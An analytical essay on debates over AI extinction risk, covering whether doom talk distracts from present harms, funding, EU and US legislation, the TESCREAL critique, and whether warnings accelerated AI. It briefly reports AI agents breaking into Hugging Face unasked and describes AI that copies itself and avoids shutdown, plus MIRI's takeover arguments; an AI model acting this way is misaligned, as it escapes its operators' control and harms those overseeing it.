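A warning is strong evidence of danger if it comes from someone who warns only when there is danger. If an executive would give the same warning either way, it should leave the odds of danger unchanged. His warning would be evidence against danger only if he were more likely to warn when there was none, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't imply that. Proof that Amodei's essays were pure salesmanship would therefore be a reason to ignore them, but not to think the danger is smaller.

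Burry said in September that the warnings were self-serving and that humanity had nothing to fear. Even if he is right about the motives, his reassurance depends entirely on his separate claim that language models will never really reason.

The same caution applies to the motives of sceptics. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who think the danger is real, say in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism* that they cannot in good faith judge whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. That is a fair rule, though their introduction promises to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Their defence of their own side is less convincing. In a footnote they deny that safety research could be much of a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off for having considered the problem even if the research proved unnecessary and all its researchers lost their jobs. That may be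 a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that nobody does it for the money.

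## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Even a sincere doom warning that earns nobody any money could do damage by drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected that "it distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender make a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They want regulators to look at wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by software that manages workers, and the often traumatic work of labelling data. They argue that company labs publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

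The charge is that governments, funders and the public would do more about present harms if people talked less about extinction. Someone can accept that all these harms are real and still doubt this causal claim. Vinsel made a similar point about wishful worries, but he was not writing about extinction.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews:

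1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - a. it increases hype and investment;
   - b. technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - d. political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

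Swoboda and colleagues conclude that talk of extinction does distract from present harms. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so he is helping to judge a complaint about his own employer. The paper states his affiliation, and a peer-reviewed version has since been published, but it is still worth checking whether the examples are strong enough.

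Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rush to build more such systems then alarmed people. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

They give a similar answer about executives. In their view, executives have access because of their wealth and position, and executives in other industries have long had it too. But they concede that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves can distract from current harms.

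Their evidence on how companies frame the discussion is mixed. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But companies apologise for whatever is in the news, so this is weak evidence of which subjects they raise by choice. Their better example is from July 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's employment agreements kept staff from warning officials about safety risks. A company that wanted the world to fear its products would have little reason to prevent such warnings, though it might still want to control who gives them.

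California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration regarded such policies as barriers to innovation, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). It therefore removed the order's protections against present harms because it wanted AI built faster, and fear of extinction played no part in the decision.

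Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since worrying about one danger can draw people's attention to others. They admit some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data makes sense for addressing present harms but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

They call the distraction claims "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling them false. Much of their evidence is that concern about present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without the warnings of extinction. Testing this requires knowing what would have happened without those warnings, which is easier to find out for public opinion than for research funding or legislation.

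### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the groups' reactions.

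Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. The extinction headlines raised their belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount, which could have been chance, in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, that belief should have fallen.

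One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for this. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The drop did not reappear when they repeated the test in the larger third experiment, where participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

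This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But participants read only five headlines, and the effect of three years of coverage could differ. They could also rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. More importantly, the researchers chose what each group would read. In a real newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests, which readers then never see. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

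However, extinction does not seem to have dominated press coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with the academic literature on AI risks and finds that journalists focus more on tangible effects on society, such as misuse, misinformation, and economic and environmental harm.

Psychologists who study climate change have a similar hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", that a new fear leaves less room for old ones. Covid-19 was a much harder test of it than a few headlines could be. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about the climate had shrunk during the pandemic. Concern about AI is newer and may be less firmly rooted.

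Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction barely holds people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy, campaigning and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that people grow more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a reason to talk more about present harms.

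### Money and research

Funding for AI safety, a field that works on catastrophic risks among others, has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists ten other funders, and its estimates for 2026 add up to roughly $1.8 billion, though its compiler warns that many are guesses and that some money is counted twice. The Future of Life Institute has received more than $600 million, according to a 2024 report cited in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

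Foundations that care about present harms have less to spend. Ten of them, including Ford, Mozilla and MacArthur, promise $500 million over five years in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year for the arts, education, labour, democracy and security combined, whereas Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

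The gap is real, but it shows displacement only if the safety money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If they had never heard that AI might cause extinction, they might well have spent more on the other causes. The critics haven't lost their funding either. The AI Now Institute, Myers West's employer, received $500,000 from the ten foundations' joint fund, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. It also received $2 million for work on AI and national security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*.

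Published research gives a fairer comparison, because researchers in the two fields compete for places at some of the same venues. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts the papers that such venues accepted:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| AI ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 5–7% throughout | 5–7% throughout |
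| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Ethics research nearly quadrupled and kept its share, so safety research must have taken its growing share from other subjects. This makes it hard to argue that safety research simply displaced ethics research. A critic could still point out that ethics fell from about nine in ten of the two fields' combined papers in 2020 to slightly under half by 2025. An official who asks researchers what is wrong with AI is now about as likely to meet someone from safety as from ethics. Research on race did not increase its share during the boom, staying between 5 and 7 per cent of ethics research every year.

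### The EU's AI Act

Kayser-Bril gives the most specific example of distraction. In early 2023, he writes, European politicians were negotiating an AI Act aimed at documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the Act threatened AI companies' profits. He argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. He compares this with Elon Musk's 2013 proposal for the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, which he says Musk used to block a high-speed railway in California. The comparison is weaker than he thinks, because Musk did not stop the railway. California began building it in 2015, though it is late and over budget.

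The order of events in Brussels does not fit his account well either. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, national governments agreed on their version, which added general-purpose models but left most of the rules for them to be decided later.

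The European Parliament voted on its own version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, twelve weeks after the pause letter and two weeks after the extinction statement. This version was stronger on present harms than the Commission's, whereas it should have been weaker if the warnings had distracted legislators. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places and to restrict emotion recognition and predictive policing, and it required an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Its committees had settled most of the text by 11 May, so of the two warnings, only the pause letter came early enough to have much influence.

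Much of the weakening came in the negotiations that followed, which ended in December 2023. By then several groups had asked for changes:

| Who | What they wanted | Their main argument | The final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in 2022 | General-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves | Risk depends on how people use a model | Agreed, but gave these models separate duties |
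| Future of Life Institute, from 2021 | Rules for general-purpose models | Their makers should share responsibility with firms that build on them | Included such rules |
| More than 150 executives, from Siemens, Renault, Airbus and others, in June 2023 | Lighter rules for these models | European competitiveness | Kept binding rules, but lighter than Parliament's |
| France, Germany and Italy, in November 2023; the French start-up Mistral also lobbied against strict rules | Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | European competitiveness | Kept binding duties, with exemptions for some open models |
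| National governments | Live facial recognition for the police | Terrorism and serious crime | Allowed it under conditions |

Those who wanted weaker rules argued mainly on grounds of competitiveness and crime, while the organisation best known for warning about extinction wanted stricter rules. Kayser-Bril could answer that the warnings had a less direct effect, by taking up negotiators' time. Negotiators did spend much of their final three-day session on general-purpose models, and they might otherwise have fought harder over facial recognition. But they would have had to discuss such models because of ChatGPT, even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

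The Act became weaker again in 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of them were due to apply from August 2026. Companies including Airbus and Mistral had asked for a two-year delay the previous summer, again for the sake of competitiveness, and the Commission also said the technical standards were not ready. The delay still counts against the view that the two kinds of rule never compete. The postponed duties protect job applicants and borrowers, while the rules for general-purpose models, including those on extreme risks, had applied since August 2025. Yet the same amendments banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.

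### American laws of 2025 and 2026

American legislators have acted on present harms and frontier models at the same time. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. That autumn California's governor signed SB 53, on the safety of frontier models. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires the makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect in January 2027.

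Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of one state law on AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. The greatest threat to these laws was a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation, which failed. It would have covered rules on deepfakes as well as catastrophic risk, and people who feared extinction campaigned against it alongside people who worried about children or discrimination.

Legislation on present harms has also suffered setbacks. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems in 2024. As in Europe, opponents argued on commercial grounds, and the state postponed the law in August 2025 after companies complained about the cost of complying.

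### Who gets invited

The critics' best reply is that this evidence doesn't measure who has power over the agenda. The public may keep worrying about biased software while officials invite people concerned with other risks to speak. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how institutions are affected, including whose expertise they rely on and what regulators focus on.

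Talk of extinction quickly reached the top of government. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 it was a topic at the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament. That November the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, and only one covered harms to society such as unfairness and threats to democracy. More than a hundred unions, charities and other groups had complained in an open letter that the government was shutting out the workers and communities AI affects most.

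Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally focuses on global dangers, just as a climate summit gives priority to warming over local air pollution. This explains the choice of topics better than the choice of guests. A union representing warehouse workers has no special knowledge of rogue AI, so officials who choose that topic have less reason to invite the union. The critics have therefore identified a way that distraction could happen without anyone changing their mind about what matters.

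The British government's later actions also support the critics. It set up the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias is one of the harms the critics had said would be neglected. But the government also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, so it was choosing among present harms as well as between present and future ones.

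American state officials provide a useful comparison because they have shown almost no interest in extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed all 18 reports that state committees on AI had published. They found that 61 per cent of the reports mentioned discrimination, but none mentioned the danger that AI might pursue goals in conflict with human ones. That danger appeared in 48 per cent of the research papers used for comparison. Some of the reports, such as Vermont's from 2020, are too old to show any effect of the 2023 warnings.

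These committees did not treat present harms thoroughly, as they should have if talk of extinction were what crowded those harms out. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks and often made vague recommendations. Alaska's committee, for example, proposed that the state "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without specifying which. Few committees heard from unions or community groups. New Jersey's committee promised to put underserved communities first, but 19 of the 35 outsiders who advised it came from industry. Executives evidently did not need talk of extinction to be heard in New Jersey, though it may have helped them get into the Bletchley Park summit.

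## Whether doom and acceleration rest on one picture of AI

The last claim in the charge is that doom warnings and promises of abundance are two versions of one view. In the 2023 New Lines Magazine essay *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Thelot names Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who each made enormous promises to investors and also warned of an AI apocalypse. Thelot compares the story to older prophecies. Optimists and doomers both await the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, but disagree about whether paradise or ruin follows.

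If both camps depend on one picture, evidence against the picture would count against both. Machines that stayed well below human ability would give people much less to fear and much less to hurry towards. But the picture contains at least five beliefs, and a person can hold some of them without the others:

- AI will far surpass people at most kinds of thinking and remake civilisation.
- This will probably happen within about ten years.
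- Someone will build such AI whatever anyone does to prevent it.
- It will act as an agent, pursuing goals that its makers may not have intended.
- The outcome depends mainly on the few people who build it.

### Who believes what

| | Immensely powerful | Soon | Whatever we do | Acts as an agent | A few builders decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | No |
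| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Mostly | It could | Partly |
| Andreessen | Yes | Gives no date | No | No | No |
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | About as much as electricity | No | No | No | No |
| Bender and Hanna | No | No | No | No | No |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. MIRI is less sure about when superintelligence will arrive. In *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, its staff write that they would not be surprised if it arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away.

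They also want a worldwide ban, so they must think people can prevent superintelligence, even though a hostile review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says they believe research will inevitably produce it. They also don't think it would help if the right people built it first. MIRI calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" rather than a national weapon.

Amodei has long expected powerful AI soon. In a 2024 interview quoted in MIRI's *The Problem*, he said a danger level called ASL-4 could arrive between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associated that level with, among other things, AI that could copy itself and indefinitely avoid being shut down. Amodei calls a pause infeasible but thinks companies and governments can slow the work. He wants careful companies to lead, which gives AI developers a large role, but he also asks for binding law.

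In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects an "intelligence takeoff", but he doesn't think it is inevitable. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it" and complains that the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, prevented the large-scale use of nuclear power. So he believes frightened people can stop a technology, which is why he attacks them. He also opposes central planning because he thinks useful knowledge is scattered among people at the edges of a market.

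Andreessen denies that AI has agency. In his earlier essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He called the idea that it might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", according to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023).

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the only one who holds all five beliefs. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he then launched an investment fund for AGI alongside a 165-page series of essays. In that series, *Situational Awareness*, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In its closing essay, *Parting Thoughts*, he expects superintelligence by the end of the decade and describes it as an "alien species" that people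 cannot yet fully control. He says America can't simply pause, because China might get there first. He thinks that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and that the fate of the world rests on them.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects. They compare it to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that trying to keep it in a few trusted hands would create its own dangers.

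Bender and Hanna reject even the comparison with electricity. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of their podcast, puts "AI" in quotation marks and treats it as an ideology, the belief that people can and should hand decisions to machines. In the 2023 reply to the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors attributed the race to build ever larger systems to decisions companies make for profit, and denied that it was preordained. They think a few privileged people are choosing what to build today, but they want everyone else to overrule those few.

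The charge that doom and acceleration rest on one picture of AI therefore fits Aschenbrenner and Amodei much better than Yudkowsky or Andreessen. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to be immensely powerful, and both reject inevitability, as the critics do, but they disagree completely about agency. Critics who mainly have the companies in mind may be satisfied with a description that fits Amodei, but that description covers the beliefs of only part of one industry and leaves out many of the people who fear AI or want more of it.

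Aschenbrenner denies that accelerationists share his picture of AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that Andreessen advertised in his Twitter name, as 404 Media reported. Aschenbrenner scornfully calls its members the real "stagnationists", because in denying the risks they also deny AGI, and expect only "cool chatbots". This is unfair to Andreessen, who hopes for much more than chatbots. But he also thinks AI has no more goals than a toaster, so he is certainly imagining a different machine from the one MIRI fears.

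A belief that both camps share may still be correct. In 1949 American physicists argued over whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. Supporters and opponents both thought that somebody could probably build one, and the United States built one three years later.

A premise that both sides share can go unexamined, though, because neither has much reason to attack it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport complains that Yudkowsky spent a long conversation explaining why superintelligence would be bad but never explained how anyone would create it. He compares this to lecturing on how to fence in a cloned tyrannosaur before anyone has shown that cloning one is possible.

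MIRI does argue part of the case elsewhere. Its researchers point out that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest, and that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These are reasons to think that AI would not stop at human level once it got there. They are weaker reasons to think that it will get there, because most work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of Go.

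### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres explain the resemblance between the camps by common ancestry. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, and Gebru and Torres set out their case in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely;
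- extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism that hoped for limitless growth;
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to the Singularity and hopes to bring it about;
- cosmism, which wants people and their machines to spread through space;
- rationalism, here the community around the web forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and have worried about AI for years;
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time;
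- longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Some of the links between these movements are personal. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom both took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability persist in the movement to build AGI. They say its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

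*The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both AI's boosters and its doomers to this bundle. The two camps do share ideas. In his manifesto, Andreessen cites Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, and wants the world's population to grow to 50 billion or more and then settle other planets. Many longtermists hope for a similar future and fear that careless AI development would destroy it. This helps explain why both camps consider AGI so important and argue about it in the same terms.

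But a shared origin does not show that two views share an error. Ronald Fisher, who helped make 0.05 the usual threshold for statistical significance, was a committed eugenicist, and researchers who study racial bias in software still use his methods. The best evidence of whether AI companies treat some groups of people badly is how they treat those people now. The argument from origins also doesn't apply to everyone who warns about AI. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they spoke publicly about extinction, and they could learn what such networks could do without relying on LessWrong.

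The TESCREAL label also groups together people who disagree. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label can point to real philosophical assumptions in Silicon Valley, but objects that Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree about very little. Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence, while Andreessen regards deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". The label would not help a legislator predict how someone would vote on a pause.

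Globaia, which summarises the paper for general readers, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know of the connection. These caveats answer the objection that Gebru and Torres misdescribe individuals, but they also mean that the ideological ancestry cannot explain why a particular engineer builds AI.

Andreessen also lumps his opponents together. He lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for the campaign against technology, as if Yudkowsky and Gebru belonged to a single movement.

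Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of attempting a system that knows everything. This proposal does not depend on the history of eugenics. An engineer can use X-rays with known diagnoses to test a program that reads X-rays, but nobody can list in advance everything that a machine meant for all purposes would have to do safely.

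### Marcus on how warnings sped up AI

In March 2026, Gary Marcus complained that doomers had sped up the technology they wanted to slow. He was building on an essay by Casey Mock about a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

exasperatedalien's *Tech-authoritarian gaslighting* quotes an account by Jasmine Sun in which Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dates the government's action against the company to 27 February. OpenAI then signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes.

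Mock blames the AI safety community for the Pentagon's desire to control AI. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), he argues that officials who keep hearing that AI is "the hinge of history" will want to control it, just as a six-year-old who sees a steady stream of McDonald's commercials will want a Happy Meal.

Marcus argues that the warnings set off a chain of effects. They gave AI companies free publicity, which helped make them rich on a promise they had not kept. They also helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Officials became so eager for the technology that they tried to seize it, and began using unreliable systems in war. Marcus gives no figures for any of these steps, and he attributes Hegseth's aggression to hype only "perhaps in part".

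Warnings attract publicity, as Coxon's post did six months later, but it is harder to show that the publicity brought in investment. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Microsoft announced its partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The boom therefore began before the best-known warnings, and investors had an obvious reason to join it because people were using the product.

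Marcus could reply that investors kept paying for years afterwards, at prices that chatbot subscriptions could not justify, and that they needed to believe in AGI to do so. He may be right, but executives were also telling investors directly to expect AGI, so he would have to separate the doomers' influence from the executives'. He offers no evidence that would do this, such as investors' memos or interviews in which they explain what convinced them.

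The claim that the doomers' warnings led to government demand is weaker still. Marcus quotes no official who gives those warnings as a reason. The Pentagon was already Anthropic's customer, and a general may dislike a supplier's restrictions without believing in superintelligence. The companies also sought government money. A guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast, quoted in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, argued that technology companies wanted government contracts because consumers were unreliable.

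Aschenbrenner's essays provide a partial test, because he appealed to the government far more directly than most doomers did. Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness* that he found it very hard to imagine anyone in the national security establishment reading them calmly. But in May 2026, Dubach concluded in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of the political recommendations remained unfulfilled or that governments had moved the other way. The labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and export controls had loosened. Officials may still have picked up the idea of a race without adopting his programme. Trump talks about AI as something to win, but he could have got that from executives or generals, or from his own liking for competition.

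Marcus also underestimates how much of the demand might be for real abilities. In the summer of 2025 he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted autonomously. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. A defence ministry has reasons to want a technology that can do this, whether or not doomers have spoken to its officials.

### Safety as a reason to found AI companies

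The history of the AI companies is better evidence that fear sped up AI. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed crediting a man who wanted to stop him, so his claim needs to be checked against other accounts.

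OpenAI's founding documents show a similar pattern. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They started OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave it $30 million in 2017, largely because of the risks of advanced AI.

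People who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who has warned for years about extinction from AI, led its first investment round of $124 million. Bankman-Fried led the next, of $580 million, in 2022. In these cases fear of AI did bring money to an AI company, some of it before ChatGPT existed. The sums were small compared with the billions that followed, but a company may need early money more than later money.

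Each company also gave the others a new competitor. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google had an unreleased chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, and then hurried to catch up. ChatGPT's success is a good reply to Marcus's argument about publicity, but not to this one, because the company that made ChatGPT was founded partly out of fear.

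Nobody knows how much this sped things up. Google, Meta or a start-up with no interest in safety might have released a similar chatbot a few months later, or Google might have kept its own unreleased for years. The founders also had other motives, including scientific curiosity, rivalry with Google and, later, a great deal of money. A historian who claims that fear caused the race would have to show that these other motives would not have been enough on their own.

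Marcus also seems wrong to blame the belief that AGI is near. When OpenAI's founders announced the company, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They did need to believe that somebody would build it anyway, since otherwise they could have tried to prevent it. A person who believed that but expected AGI in fifty years could have founded the same company for the same reason. Yudkowsky feared AGI as much as they did but ended up asking governments to ban it.

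### Whether anyone can control it, and whether anyone has to build it

MIRI doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence, because developers do not write its goals directly. They train a system by rewarding behaviour, and the system may acquire goals that only happen to produce that behaviour in training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate sweet and fatty food when it was scarce. Their descendants kept the taste and invented junk food. Like Bostrom, MIRI then argues that a machine can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. MIRI's researchers add that developers may get only one try, and its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene.

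Andreessen thinks this is superstition because animals got their urge to survive from evolution and AI is only code. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on such an urge. MIRI defines a machine as having a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular result, as a chess program does when it plays for checkmate. Andreessen also says that people own and control AI, but OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so ownership doesn't guarantee control.

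Aschenbrenner takes a position between them, calling the risks "manageable" if people prepare properly. Aaronson notes that Aschenbrenner worries less about a superintelligence that turns everyone into paperclips than about one that does the bidding of an authoritarian government. A reliable method of making AI obey would remove most of MIRI's reason for alarm, but it would also let such a government control a superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner fears.

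The evidence so far does not settle which side is right. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that they leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last matters because developers could learn a great deal from years of failures by weaker systems, or very little. Andreessen leaves the same questions open in his manifesto and is just as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares.

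People also disagree about whether building such AI is optional, but this disagreement does not separate doomers from accelerationists. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can choose not to build it. MIRI proposes an "off-switch", which would track the necessary hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that governments could stop the work if they chose. Andreessen agrees that people can stop AI, and he campaigns against those who try. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think somebody will build it, so the remaining choices are who builds it and how fast.

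On this point the ethics scholars are closer to Yudkowsky than to either of the other two. Gebru and Yudkowsky would give a researcher at an AI company much the same advice, to stop trying to build a machine that can do everything, but for very different reasons.

Inevitability is the most convenient of the five beliefs for an AI company because it makes building AI seem less like a choice. The belief can also help to fulfill itself. In 2015 Altman wanted to build AI because Google would otherwise do it first. Once OpenAI existed, Google and everyone who trusted neither company had the same reason to hurry.

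## What nearness contributes to the case for a pause and the case for a race

People who want to pause AI and people who want to race to build it often both argue for acting now because transformative AI may be only a few years away. The nearness assumption is the stronger belief that it will probably arrive within about ten years.

### The pause case in four premises

1. Transformative AI may come soon.
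2. People are not ready for it.
3. Getting ready takes time.
4. A pause would provide that time.

Therefore companies should halt or slow frontier development now.

The 2023 pause letter cited the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for planning for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, and said that "this level of planning and management is not happening" (Future of Life Institute). The letter gave no date for transformative AI, but its request for a pause of only six months suggests that the signatories didn't think it was fifty years away.

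Amodei rejects a full pause but accepts the first three premises. In a January 2026 essay reported by Axios, he wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its institutions are ready. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares those institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

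The first premise claims only that transformative AI may arrive soon. Sceptics will object that nobody can predict when it will arrive, which is largely true, but people insure their houses without predicting a fire. The argument depends on how large the chance must be to justify acting on it.

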